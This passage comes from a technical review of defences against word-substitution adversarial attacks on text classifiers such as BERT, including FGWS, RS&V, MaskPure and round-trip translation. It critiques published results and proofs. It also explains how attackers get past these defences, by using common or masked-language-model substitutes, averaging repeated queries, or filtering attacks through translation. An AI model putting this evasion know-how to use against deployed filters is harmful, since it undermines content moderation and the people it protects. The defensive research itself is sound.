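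Some of FGWS's over-corrections change the meaning of the text. In a clean negative review, it replaced "jersey shore techno" with "new sea music", and the label changed to positive. In a favourable DVD review, "i wholeheartedly recommend this dvd" became "i disagree recommend this dvd", and the label changed to negative. Word vectors group words that appear in similar contexts, so a word's neighbours may be related to it without sharing its meaning.

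False alarms also limit FGWS as a detector. If 100 of 10,000 texts were successful PWWS attacks and the SST-2 rates applied, FGWS would flag about 66 of the attacks along with 1,129 clean texts. Raising γ reduces false alarms but causes FGWS to miss more attacks. With false positive rates of 1% and 5%, FGWS caught between 31.7% and 67.2% of the attacks on SST-2, depending on the attack and the setting.

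### Substitutes that are not rare

FGWS doesn't have access to the original word, so it can only compare a substitute's frequency with a fixed threshold, not with the frequency of the word it replaced. In one IMDb review, the genetic attack changed "the same old killings" to "the same ancient killings". "Ancient" occurs about 160 times in the training texts, compared with about 3,070 for "old", but that was still enough to pass the threshold. FGWS changed nothing, so the classifier's label remained wrong.

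DISP restored the label of that review, but by accident. It kept "ancient" and changed "not a repulsive film" to "not a good film".

Word frequency can't help detect a substitute that is as common as the original word. Mozes and colleagues ran a preliminary test in which attacks could use only substitutes of equal frequency. The attacks became much weaker because they had fewer words to choose from, which counts in favour of FGWS. But Mozes and colleagues give no figures and leave open whether FGWS would stop the attacks that still succeeded.

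Other attacks already insert words nearly as common as the ones they remove, without being required to. BERT-Attack, like BAE, takes its substitutes from a masked language model. On Yelp business reviews, *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) found that the median word BERT-Attack removed occurred 4,521 times in the training texts, and the median word it inserted occurred 3,398 times. For TextFooler, the medians were 4,240 and 19. The paper suggests that BERT-Attack can use common words because it has the weakest limits on changes in meaning.

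A common word can mislead the classifier if it is more common in texts from another class. About 75% of the words that BERT-Attack removed from the Yelp reviews had their highest relative frequency in reviews with the correct label, compared with only 36% of the words it inserted.

People also attack with fairly common words. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) studied 170 film reviews that crowdworkers had altered. On average, the original words were about 1.8 times as frequent as the workers' substitutes, compared with 12 times for TextFooler (d = 0.2 versus 0.8). The study did not test FGWS on these reviews, but many of the substitutes would probably pass its threshold.

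Later tests confirm that FGWS is weaker against more careful attacks. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduces a benchmark for detectors. Its attacks include BAE and a version of TextFooler with a much stricter similarity filter. The table shows the share of attacks on RoBERTa that FGWS caught when it was allowed to wrongly flag 10% of clean texts.

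| Attack | IMDb | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 92.1% | 86.6% | 80.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.1% | 78.8% | 61.6% |
| TextFooler, stricter filter | 69.2% | 58.9% | too few attacks |
| BAE | 61.5% | 53.3% | 36.1% |

Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, found a similar drop with a smaller relative of BERT. FGWS caught 84.6% of PWWS attacks on AG News but only 44.0% of BAE attacks. On short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, it caught 67.8% of PWWS attacks and 18.5% of BAE attacks.

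More recent papers report broadly similar results. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) tested FGWS on four datasets with equal numbers of attacked and clean texts, and FGWS classified 80% to 90% of them correctly. *RTD-Guard* still lists BAE as the weak point of FGWS.

Yoo and colleagues say the drop occurs because FGWS relies on rare words. That is probably only part of the reason, because BAE's substitutes are often rare too. In *BERT is Robust!*, the median word BAE inserted occurred 4 times in the AG News training texts, compared with 18 for TextFooler.

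The replacement step may be the bigger problem. BAE chooses words that fit the gap but need not be synonyms of the original, so FGWS might correctly identify BAE's word and still find no synonym that restores the original meaning. Word vectors from the study of human attackers support this explanation. BAE's substitutes were further from the original words than those of any other attack, with an average distance of 0.69, compared with 0.57 for TextFooler.

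Misspellings cause the same difficulty more obviously, because a misspelt word is usually very rare but has no entry in a thesaurus. For this reason, *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) gives no FGWS results for two letter-level attacks.

Yoo and colleagues also tried stronger versions of TextFooler and PWWS, which kept changing words until the classifier was more than 90% confident in the wrong label. FGWS did slightly better against these, presumably because they changed more words. But these attacks were not designed to avoid rare words, so this was not an adaptive test of FGWS.

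### ADFAR: adding randomness

An attacker who knows the rule can predict every FGWS replacement. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, keep the preference for common words but choose among them at random. In their system, ADFAR, a single BERT model both labels the text and judges whether someone has attacked it, and the system keeps the label if the text seems clean.

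If a text appears to have been attacked, ADFAR selects about 30% of its words for replacement. It starts with words that occur fewer than 200 times in a general frequency list, then picks the rest at random, skipping words such as "the". For each selected word, it finds the 20 words with the closest vectors, keeps the ten most common and substitutes one of those at random. BERT then labels the new text.

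The randomness is meant to confuse the attacker's search. If ADFAR makes different changes each time, the attacker can't easily tell whether its own substitution lowered the classifier's confidence.

On a set of short film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.2% to 16.9%. Accuracy under attack was 66.0% with ADFAR and 42.2% with DISP. Bao and colleagues then added ADFAR's parts one at a time:

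| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 16.9% |
| With attacked texts in training | 85.6% | 34.6% |
| With random replacement as well | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| With the attack detector as well | 86.6% | 66.0% |

Random replacement accounts for most of the improvement. The detector raises clean accuracy by 1.6 points because it exempts most clean texts from rewriting, but it lowers accuracy under attack by 6.8 points because it also exempts some attacked texts. By the break-even formula, the detector improves overall accuracy on these reviews as long as attacks make up less than about 19% of the texts.

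ADFAR also kept 74.2% accuracy under PWWS and 70.4% under a genetic attack, though it was trained on neither. But none of the three attacks takes its substitutes from a masked language model. Unlike FGWS, ADFAR can replace a common substitute, but only if the random selection includes it. Bao and colleagues report no test against an attacker who submits each text several times and averages the results, which would cancel out some of the randomness.

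### TextShield: choosing words by their influence

Besides being rare, the words that an attack substitutes have an unusually strong effect on the label. In an example from Mosca and colleagues, an attack changed a negative review's label to positive by replacing "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly". Removing "tough" alone restored the negative label, whereas removing "worst" from the original review had not changed the label.

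Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, use this influence to find suspicious words. Their detector first decides whether the text is an attack, using four measures of how strongly each word affects the prediction. If it is, a corrector takes the simplest of those measures, the rate at which the probability of the predicted label changes as the word's vector changes:

Rᵢ = |∂P(ŷ | x) / ∂wᵢ|

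Here wᵢ is the vector of the i-th word, and averaging over its components gives a single number. A word is a suspect if

Rᵢ > R_min + β(R_max − R_min)

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest values in the text. The best setting was β = 0.4. If the values ran from 0.1 to 0.6, for example, the corrector would replace every word above 0.3. Like FGWS, it chooses the most frequent synonym.

Shen and colleagues tested whether word frequency could identify the words to replace as well as influence did. When the corrector selected rare words instead of influential ones, accuracy on attacked texts fell by 7.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the attack. Replacing all the nouns and verbs lowered accuracy less, by 5.8 to 7.0 points. In this test, common replacements were useful, but rarity was a poor guide to which words needed replacing.

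On AG News, PWWS lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.6% to 68.0%. TextShield raised it to 90.0% and lowered accuracy on clean texts by only 0.6 points. Clean accuracy fell more on IMDb, from 92.3% to 88.3%. When Shen and colleagues combined their corrector with FGWS as the detector, accuracy under PWWS on AG News was 79.3%.

BERT-Attack, which substitutes more common words, was harder for both defenses. It cut BERT's accuracy on AG News to 9.6%. The FGWS version raised this to 46.7% and TextShield to only 63.0%, even though Shen and colleagues had trained TextShield's detector on BERT-Attack's output for this test.

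TextShield also loses much of the convenience of rewriting. FGWS needs only word counts and the classifier's output, but TextShield has to calculate gradients inside the classifier, which a user who only rents access to it usually can't do.

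## Random replacement and voting

DISP, FGWS and TextShield look for words that an attacker may have changed. Other defences instead make several copies of the incoming text, edit each copy at random, run the classifier on all of them and combine the results. The edits may replace words with synonyms, delete words, mask and refill words, or translate the text into a randomly chosen language and back. ADFAR also replaced words at random, but it didn't combine the labels of several copies by vote.

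### Why random edits can undo an attack

Suppose a classifier adds up word scores and returns positive for any total above zero. A favourable review scores +7. An attacker replaces four words, and each replacement lowers the total by 2, bringing it to −1. After three replacements the total was still +1, so the attack works only with all four. An edit to any of the four words restores the correct label if it raises the total by more than 1.

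Attacks such as TextFooler stop as soon as the label changes, so many attacked texts no longer fool the model when only some of the attacker's words remain. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies random masking to systems that rank documents, is based on the premise that this is usually true.

Random edits also tend to move the total toward the correct label. The attacker chose each substitute because it did more damage than the other candidates, so a random synonym of that substitute will probably do less. Edits to the other words are less predictable, since some raise the total and some lower it.

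If a program replaces each word with a probability of 60%, independently of the rest, the chances for four altered words are

all four untouched: 0.4⁴ ≈ 2.6%

all four replaced: 0.6⁴ ≈ 13%

In the remaining 84% or so of copies, the program replaces one, two or three of the four altered words. It almost never recovers the original text, so random replacement has to work by disrupting the attack. If each altered word has ten synonyms and one of them is the original, the program restores a given word 6% of the time, and all four in about one copy out of 77,000.

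Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, tested the idea by masking words. They ran TextFooler on 1,000 AG News items that a simple neural classifier had labelled correctly, then replaced random words with an "unknown" marker. With 40% of the words masked, the classifier still labelled more than 90% of the clean items correctly and recovered the correct label for about half of the attacked items. Random synonyms worked better than masks on both clean and attacked items.

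Wang and colleagues conclude that the attacker's substitutions depend on one another and that masking breaks the combination. That may be right, but the result would look much the same if the attacked texts had only just crossed the decision boundary. Masking only the words the attacker left unchanged would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper does not report this test.

### Randomized Substitution and Vote

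The defence that Wang and colleagues built on this result, RS&V, works as follows:

1. **Exempt common words.** The program sets aside the most frequent words in the training texts (the top 2% in the main setting), because replacing words such as "the" does harm and no good.
2. **Pick words.** In a fresh copy of the text, it picks words at random from the rest. The rate is 60% for AG News and for questions from Yahoo! Answers, and 80% for the longer IMDb reviews.
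3. **Replace them.** Each chosen word gives way to a random synonym from WordNet or from up to six close neighbours by word vector.
4. **Sum the outputs.** The program makes 25 copies this way, runs the classifier f on each copy xᵢ, and adds up the scores for each label. The label with the highest sum is the voted label: ŷᵥ = argmax Σ f(xᵢ).
5. **Compare.** If the voted label differs from the classifier's label for the unedited text, the program reports an attack and returns the voted label.

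RS&V always returns the voted label, since the choice makes no difference when the two labels agree. The alarm only adds a warning. The procedure runs the classifier 26 times per text but needs no training and no access to the model's internals.

The published pseudocode calculates the number of replacements from the length of the whole text, including words exempt from replacement. If a quarter of the words were exempt, a 60% rate would replace 80% of the others, and the chance that a copy kept all four words altered by an attacker would be only 0.16%.

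One of the paper's examples is a news item about a security flaw in web browsers. TextFooler changed "features" to "hallmarks", "flaw" to "weakness" and several other words, which changed the label from science and technology to world news, with 54.2% confidence. One RS&V copy restored both "features" and "flaw", but it also changed "puts users at risk" to "blue users at risk". Another copy contained "poses users at risk" and replaced "Tabbed searches" with "Tabbed look". Together, the copies gave the correct label 93.6% confidence, compared with 61.5% for FGWS and 56.6% for DISP.

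Over-corrections like "blue users" are common in RS&V, but they do less damage than in a defence that produces a single text, such as FGWS, which makes the same mistake every time the same word appears. RS&V makes different mistakes in different copies, so they partly cancel when the program adds up the outputs.

The table gives average accuracy over five attacks in a static test. Clean accuracy is for the undefended classifier and for RS&V.

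| Dataset and classifier | Clean: none → RS&V | Attacked: no defence | DISP | FGWS | RS&V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, simple network | 92.1% → 91.3% | 36.8% | 76.0% | 77.1% | 86.0% |
| IMDb, simple network | 87.2% → 86.3% | 5.7% | 49.3% | 68.9% | 80.3% |
| IMDb, BERT | 91.9% → 92.1% | 14.6% | 66.6% | 82.0% | 88.7% |
| Yahoo! Answers, BERT | 76.7% → 75.8% | 15.5% | 52.4% | 63.8% | 69.5% |

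On AG News, RS&V loses 0.8 points on clean texts and gains 49.2 on attacked ones, so by these figures it breaks even when attacks make up 1.6% of the traffic. However, testing on saved attack texts overstates the benefit of any defence that disturbs the input, and RS&V disturbs it more than most.

### When a vote helps

If each of 25 copies independently gets the correct label with probability p, the chance that at least 13 of them do is

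P(majority correct) = Σ C(25, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)²⁵⁻ⁱ, for i from 13 to 25

where C(25, i) is the number of ways to choose i copies out of 25.

| Each copy correct | Majority correct |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2% |
| 40% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 85% |
| 70% | 98% |

Voting amplifies any tendency the copies already have. If the classifier is right on modestly more than half of the copies, the vote is almost certain to be right, but if it is wrong on more than half, the vote is less reliable than a single copy.

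The formula holds for a single text with its own p, because the program draws that text's copies separately. It doesn't hold for a defence's average accuracy per copy, because p varies from text to text. The 25 copies all come from one text and go through one classifier, so if one copy gets the wrong label, the others probably will too. Suppose that p is 90% for half of the attacked texts and 30% for the other half. A single random copy is then right 60% of the time on average, and putting 60% into the formula gives 85%. But the vote gets nearly all of the first half right and about 2% of the second half, which makes 51% overall, and adding more copies wouldn't help.

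In the tests by Wang and colleagues, accuracy rose as they increased the number of copies from one to about ten, then levelled off. This suggests that most of their saved attack texts had a p above one half.

The number of copies can vary from text to text. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) first compares the outputs of two classifiers and treats a text as attacked if they differ by more than a threshold, even when both give the same label. It then keeps producing altered copies until a statistical test finds enough evidence for one label. The more evenly the copies are split between labels, the more of them the test needs.

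RS&V sums the classifier's outputs across copies instead of counting votes, and the two methods can give different labels. Suppose the classifier gives three copies of a review a 55%, 55% and 5% probability of being positive. A vote count would return positive, two to one, but the sum returns negative because the probabilities total 1.15 for positive and 1.85 for negative. Summing gives more weight to confident predictions, which helps when they are more likely to be correct. But classifiers can be confidently wrong about adversarial examples, and then one misclassified copy can outweigh two correctly classified ones.

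### Attacking a defence that changes every time

Wang and colleagues also ran an adaptive test, in which all five attacks could query the defended system. They did this only for AG News and the simple network, and left out DISP because it would have taken too much computation.

| Attack | FGWS, static | FGWS, adaptive | RS&V, static | RS&V, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
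| PWWS | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Particle swarm | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| TextFooler | 77.5% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| HLA | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

FGWS lost nearly 30 points on average and ended not far above the undefended classifier. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks used common words, which FGWS does not replace.

RS&V lost only about one point on average, and under HLA, an attack that uses labels but not scores, it did slightly better in the adaptive test than in the static one. This is odd because an attacker who can query the defended system can always reuse the texts from the static test, so adaptive attacks should do at least as well. Wang and colleagues believe that the random edits disrupted the attacks' search, which is also the idea behind ADFAR. This is the most likely explanation, but they, like ADFAR's developers, report no test against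 an attacker who averages the scores from repeated queries.

SAFER, which also combines the classifier's outputs over copies with random synonyms, did much worse when Li and colleagues compared defences on AG News. With averaged outputs, it kept only 31.8% accuracy under TextFooler, against 19.1% for an undefended BERT. They averaged over 100 copies, four times as many as RS&V uses, which gives the attacker a steadier score. They also made SAFER take its synonyms from a different source than the attacker's. When they let it use the attacker's synonyms, accuracy rose to 46.6%. RS&V takes its synonyms from WordNet, as PWWS does, and from the same kind of adjusted word vectors as TextFooler, so that overlap may partly explain its results. The classifiers and attack settings also differed, so these results don't show how much each factor contributed.

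#### What the attacker sees

The method of combining copies also determines how much information reaches the attacker. Gietz and Kalita (2024), in *MaskPure*, give an example in which five copies assign the first of two labels probabilities of 90%, 76%, 100%, 81% and 16%. A service could report any of three scores for that label:

- the average, which is 72.6%
- the share of votes, which is 80%
- 100%, because the label won.

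The average score across the copies changes a little with almost every edit to the text. The share of votes changes only when a copy's label changes, and a score based only on the winning label stays at 100% until that label changes. TextFooler needs small score changes to rank words and compare synonyms, so it gets little useful information when the service shows only the winner.

Li and colleagues found that using votes instead of averaged outputs raised SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 78.6%. With random masking, voting raised accuracy from 21.5% to 68.6% when 5% of the words in each copy were masked, and from 37.9% to 47.9% when 90% were masked. Voting hides the most from the attacker when masking is light, because the copies are nearly identical and tend to vote the same way.

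A company may have good reasons to hide its scores, and doing so stops attacks that depend on them. But it could hide them without editing any text. The fair comparison would be with an undefended classifier that also shows only its label, which Li and colleagues don't include. They recommend averaged outputs for testing whether a defence works. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) favours majority votes for groups of image classifiers, but also proposes ways to attack them.

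Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, found direct evidence that randomness can make a classifier look more robust than it is. They trained a classifier on randomly masked texts, then attacked it while it averaged its scores over different numbers of masked copies of each text. With five words masked, attacks succeeded 68.4% of the time against one copy, 86.3% against five and 96.3% against fifty. Using more copies makes the defence more accurate on saved texts, but it weakened the defence here because averaging gave the attacker a more reliable score. Moon and colleagues conclude that random masking had mostly hidden information from the attacker and had done little to make the classifier itself more robust.

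Their own defence, RSMI, masks words that strongly affect the prediction and adds random noise inside the network. They took the attacked texts that had fooled it and reclassified each one 1,000 times with fresh randomness. In any one run, RSMI labelled most of these texts correctly. This means that many of the attacks had succeeded partly by luck.

Random replacement helps against an attacker who gets one try, but not against one who can send the same text repeatedly. If a spam message gets through 30% of the time, at least one of five attempts will succeed 83% of the time. A service that randomises its edits would have to limit repeats, or fix the random choices for each text so that resending it gives the same result.

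### Voting over sentences

Swenor and Kalita (2022), in *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models*, applied random edits to each sentence of IMDb reviews. Their main method makes seven copies of each sentence and five random edits to each copy. Each edit picks a random word and spell-checks it, replaces it with a random WordNet synonym, or deletes it. The classifier labels every copy of every sentence, and the review gets the majority label.

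A version that needs less computation picks a random sentence, makes a single random edit and classifies the result. It does this 41 times and uses the majority label.

Swenor and Kalita tested both versions on 100 attacked reviews for each attack except one by Kuleshov and colleagues, which replaces 10% to 30% of the words with synonyms. For that attack they used 77 reviews. The classifier was 80% accurate on unattacked reviews.

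| Attack | No defence | Seven copies, five edits | 41 copies, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 33% | 80.8% | 78.4% |
| DeepWordBug | 34% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Faster genetic | 44% | 82.2% | 82.8% |
| Kuleshov | 0% | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| PWWS | 0% | 81.8% | 79.2% |
| TextBugger | 6% | 79.2% | 77.0% |
| TextFooler | 1% | 83.2% | 80.2% |

These look like nearly complete recoveries, and Swenor and Kalita offer a proof that the method should overcome attacks. The proof doesn't hold up. For a review with N sentences of m words each, l copies per sentence and k edits per copy, their first proposition gives the probability that the defence picks a certain word as

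N · l · m! / (k! (m − k)!)

For ten sentences of 20 words, with the paper's settings of seven copies and five edits, this comes to 1,085,280, but a probability can't exceed one. The fraction m!/(k!(m − k)!) is the number of ways to choose k words out of m, not the probability of choosing a particular word.

If the five edits fall on different words in a 20-word sentence, a given word has a 5/20, or 25%, chance of being edited in any one copy. The chance that at least one of the seven copies has an edit at that word is 87%. But the decision depends on a majority, and the chance that four or more copies have an edit there is only 7%.

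Even an edit that hits the attacker's word rarely restores the original. A spelling checker leaves "spotless" alone because it is a real word, and deleting it doesn't bring back "perfect". Replacing it with a random synonym could, but if the three kinds of edit are equally likely and "spotless" has ten synonyms, including "perfect", this happens in only one in 30 edits to the word. The word has a 25% chance of being edited at all, so the method restores "perfect" in fewer than 1% of copies.

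The proof also assumes that attackers change words at random. Its second proposition is that the defence succeeds if it makes more edits than the attacker did. But most of TextFooler's effect comes from selecting words carefully.

The version that uses less computation makes it hard to credit the edits for the recovery. If TextFooler altered about 6% of the words, as in Jin and colleagues' test on IMDb, only two or three of the 41 random edits would land on an altered word. The other copies would still contain all the attacker's words, yet accuracy rose from 1% to 80.2%.

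Splitting the review into sentences probably accounts for part of the gain. If an attack barely flips the label of a whole review, the classifier may still label most of its sentences correctly when it reads them one at a time. The defence did worst against the Kuleshov attack, which spreads its changes through up to 30% of the words.

The other part may come from a change of classifier. Swenor and Kalita built the attacks against one BERT model and measured the damage on that model, but they appear to have run the defence with a different classifier, Hugging Face's standard sentiment tool. Attacked texts often fail to fool a model they weren't made for. Running the second classifier on the attacked reviews without the defence would show how much of the recovery came from the change of classifier. Swenor and Kalita don't report that figure or the defence's accuracy on unattacked reviews.

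The samples are also small. With 100 reviews and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error from sampling reviews is about 4 points. The settings were chosen from a few runs against BAE, in which seven copies gave 79% accuracy and ten gave 50%, with the same number of edits per copy. Adding three copies shouldn't lower accuracy by 29 points, so something other than the vote must have affected that result.

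### Masking and refilling

RS&V chooses synonyms at random, without considering the rest of the sentence, which is how it produced "blue users at risk". A masked language model can choose words that fit. Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, mask random words in ten copies of a text, insert some extra masks between words, and use BERT to fill them all in. They then run the classifier on the ten refilled copies and average its probabilities.

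The idea comes from image defences that add random noise to a picture and then use a generative model to remove it, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes the method as a one-step forerunner of later text defences that remove noise gradually, some of them inside the classifier.

Unlike DISP, this method doesn't have to decide which words look altered, but it replaces many words that nobody attacked.

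#### Small and large synonym lists

Li, Song and Qiu ran their attacks against the complete system, so these are adaptive results. They varied how many substitutes the attacker could try for each word. The small list had 12 candidates, and the large one had 50 for TextFooler and 48 for BERT-Attack. All figures are for BERT.

| Dataset and attack | Small list: no defence | Small list: refilled | Large list: no defence | Large list: refilled |
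|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, TextFooler | 20.4% | 81.5% | 2.8% | 51.0% |
| IMDb, BERT-Attack | 18.5% | 76.7% | 3.2% | 44.5% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 32.8% | 61.5% | 19.4% | 34.9% |
| AG News, BERT-Attack | 34.3% | 49.7% | 14.1% | 22.5% |

The defence lost about 30 points on IMDb when the attacker had the longer list of 50 candidate words. Li, Song and Qiu argue that long lists include words that damage the meaning, so some of the extra successes may not be fair adversarial examples. The objection is reasonable, but they didn't check how many of those texts had changed meaning, and 50 candidates is TextFooler's standard setting.

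Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points on IMDb and 1.4 on AG News. With the long list, the accuracy gained on attacked texts offsets the accuracy lost on clean ones when TextFooler attacks make up about 2% of the texts on IMDb. On AG News, the attacks must make up about 8% of the texts for TextFooler and 14% for BERT-Attack.

Much of the protection comes from retraining. In the main tests, one BERT model both fills the masks and classifies the text, and its training includes deliberately shifted word vectors. On a smaller set of IMDb reviews, using the short list, this version kept 86% accuracy under TextFooler. Accuracy was 72% when an ordinary BERT model filled the masks and a separate, ordinary classifier labeled the text. Only that simpler version can go in front of a classifier that someone else controls.

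The simpler version's accuracy fell from 72% to 20% when it used one copy instead of ten, but using many more than ten brought no further gain. Li, Song and Qiu suspect that averaging over more copies smooths the score and so helps the attacker, as Moon and colleagues saw with masks alone. Extra copies reduce the defence's own random errors, but also the noise that hinders the attacker.

#### MaskPure

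Gietz and Kalita kept the masking and refilling but used separate models to refill and classify the text. Their method, MaskPure, masks 30% of the words in each of 11 copies of the input. A BERT model trained further on texts from the same dataset fills the gaps, and an unmodified classifier labels the results. The table gives accuracy on AG News, again with the attacker querying the complete system.

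| System | TextFooler, 12 synonyms | TextFooler, 50 synonyms | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.5% | 16.5% | 37.1% |
| MaskPure, averaged outputs | 63.9% | 53.5% | 68.9% |
| MaskPure, share of votes | 76.3% | 69.3% | 79.2% |
| MaskPure, winning label only | 85.8% | 84.0% | 87.8% |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 96% in every version. The three MaskPure rows use the same masks and refilling, so the 30-point difference between 53.5% and 84.0% comes from how the system combines and reports its results. When the service shows only the winning label, the longer synonym list hardly helps TextFooler, presumably because the label alone doesn't reveal which of the 50 candidates does the most damage.

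Gietz and Kalita present their best figure, 85.8%, as a large improvement on the 61.5% that Li, Song and Qiu reported for the short list. But the earlier system showed the attacker its averaged probabilities. When MaskPure does the same, it scores 63.9% against 61.5% on the short list and 53.5% against 34.9% on the long one. It does worse on IMDb with the short list, scoring 73.0% against 81.5%, though Gietz and Kalita tested only 100 reviews. MaskPure still has a practical advantage because it doesn't require any change to the classifier.

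#### Fluent refills with the wrong meaning

As with BAE, a masked language model may insert a word that fits the gap but reverses the meaning. For example, in the review "the plot was slow but the acting was superb", if the program masks only "superb", the word "but" still suggests a contrast, and the model may well predict "great". If the program also masks "but", the input becomes "the plot was slow ___ the acting was ___". The model could then fill the gaps with "and" and "poor", producing a review that reads naturally but is now entirely negative.

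Further training on film reviews, as in MaskPure, doesn't prevent this, because film reviews contain phrases like "the acting was poor". Any of the attacker's words left in a copy can also mislead the model, as they can with DISP.

Voting limits the damage on clean texts. At a masking rate of 30%, about 70% of the copies still contain "superb", so they usually outvote the rest.

Refills also change the meaning in less harmful ways. In an example from Li, Song and Qiu, a reviewer who buys a lot of gadgets wrote "I keep running out of space on powerboards". TextFooler changed this to "I kept working out of spaces on powerboards", which didn't fool the defended classifier. One refilled copy then said "working out of bed on powerboards", and another said "working out of them on skateboards". The classifier still gave the correct label, positive, between 76% and 81% confidence on the four refilled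 copies shown, because the review's opinion didn't depend on those words.

Larger models bring other problems. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), a prompted language model fills the masks. With early versions of the prompt, it sometimes changed unmasked words or refused to restore a text it classed as inappropriate. In a filter for abusive comments, such refusals would occur on the texts the filter is meant to detect.

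Refilling can also be used only to detect attacks. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* reports an F1 score of 0.985 for detecting TextFooler attacks against BERT on AG News. Like RTD-Guard, such a detector doesn't supply the correct label.

#### One decisive word

Majority voting can preserve an attacker's word just as it preserves "superb" in a clean review. If an attack depends on one substituted word, 30% masking leaves that word in place in 70% of the copies, and the chance that a majority of 11 copies mask it is only about 8%. If an attack needs all four of its altered words, each copy has a 76% chance of masking at least one, and a majority of the copies do so about 97% of the time. Light masking therefore works well against attacks that need several altered words but does little against one well-chosen change. RS&V's higher rate of 60% selects a given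 word in a majority of its 25 copies about 85% of the time, but the defense must still replace it with a word that doesn't mislead the classifier.

The same arithmetic limits what a defence can guarantee. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, mask words without refilling them and calculate how many changes a label is certain, with high statistical confidence, to survive. If a text has j words, each copy keeps k of them and the attacker alters d, the chance that a copy keeps at least one altered word is

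Δ = 1 − C(j − d, k) / C(j, k)

Copies that keep none of the altered words look exactly as they would have without the attack. If 90% of the words in a 40-word text are masked, each copy keeps four words, and five altered words show up in about 43% of the copies. The label is safe if

p − βΔ > 0.5

where p is the probability that a masked copy of the original text gets the correct label, and β is the same probability for copies that keep at least one of the attacked positions. Zeng and colleagues could guarantee the labels of more than half of the AG News texts against any change of five words. This takes very heavy masking. Gietz and Kalita list the method's accuracy as 91.1% with 90% of the words masked and 96.2% with 40% masked.

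Gietz and Kalita apply the same formula to MaskPure and report that the typical AG News text is safe against one altered word at masking rates from 10% to 50%. Their own approximation doesn't support this. They set β equal to p, and for a single altered word Δ is simply the share of words that a copy keeps. The condition then becomes

p × (share of words masked) > 0.5

Since p can't exceed one, no text can meet this condition when the program masks half the words or fewer. At the 30% rate that MaskPure used against the attacks, the left side is at most 0.3.

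## Round-trip translation as a repair, and the errors it adds

Round-trip translation converts the whole text into a pivot language, such as French or Chinese, and then back into English before it reaches the classifier. The translator works from the full text, so each word's meaning should survive even though the wording changes. A masked language model, by contrast, has to replace a word without having it as input, so it can fill "the acting was ___" with "poor" whatever the original word was. Round-trip translation needs no training on attacks and no access to the classifier, and ready-made translators are easy to find.

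### Why odd wording tends to disappear

Write x for the incoming English text, z for its translation into the pivot language and u for any English text that might come back. The first translator picks the most probable z given x, and the second picks the most probable u given z. The second translator never sees x, so it can't know which of several English synonyms the text contained. By Bayes' rule, its choice depends on two things:

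P(u | z) ∝ P(z | u) · P(u)

P(z | u) is the chance that u would be translated as z, and P(u) is how common u is in English. Suppose "exquisite" becomes a certain pivot word 80% of the time and "superb" becomes the same word 40% of the time, but "superb" is ten times as common. The odds that the pivot word came from "superb" rather than "exquisite" are then 0.4 × 10 to 0.8 × 1, or five to one. A translator learns these odds from its training texts, so it tends to return the more common word. This resembles the frequency rule in FGWS, except that the translator also uses the rest of the sentence.

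Translation models also smooth out odd grammar. *Sometimes We Want Translationese* (2021) reports that models given sentences with scrambled word order often translated them as if the words were in their original order.

Round-trip translation could repair the attacked review from the first section, "the plot was slow but the acting was exquisite", which the toy classifier scored −2. Translating it into Chinese might turn "exquisite" into *jingzhan*, a word for great skill that often describes acting. Translating it back could then produce "superb", which raises the score to +1 and restores the positive label.

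"A leisurely film with great music" scores +2. An attacker changes "leisurely" to "slow", the total drops to 0, and the label becomes negative. "Slow" is a common word with an exact equivalent in Chinese (*man*), so round-trip translation returns it as "slow" and the attack still works. The label could still return to positive by chance if translation changed "great" to "excellent", which would raise the total to +1 but leave the attacker's word in place.

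Rare words can survive round-trip translation too. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a review of an Indian musical, in which "gorgeous" became the more common "beautiful" but "exquisitely" became "in an exquisite way". In another example from the paper, TextFooler changed "comedy and romance" to "mockery and ballad". "Ballad" has a direct counterpart in French and German, so a faithful translator would probably return it unchanged.

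Round-trip translation changes very little in a text that already reads like a translation. In *Machine Translated Text Detection Through Text Similarity with Round-Trip Translation*, Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2021) translated a human-written sentence into Russian and back, and "assumes immense importance" became "take on great significance". The same round trip changed only one word, "tremendous" to "great", in a version that Google had translated from Russian. Attackers can exploit this stability by keeping only the altered texts that still fool the classifier after round-trip translation, as Bhandari and Chen did in *Lost In Translation* (2023).

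### Translating after the attack and during it

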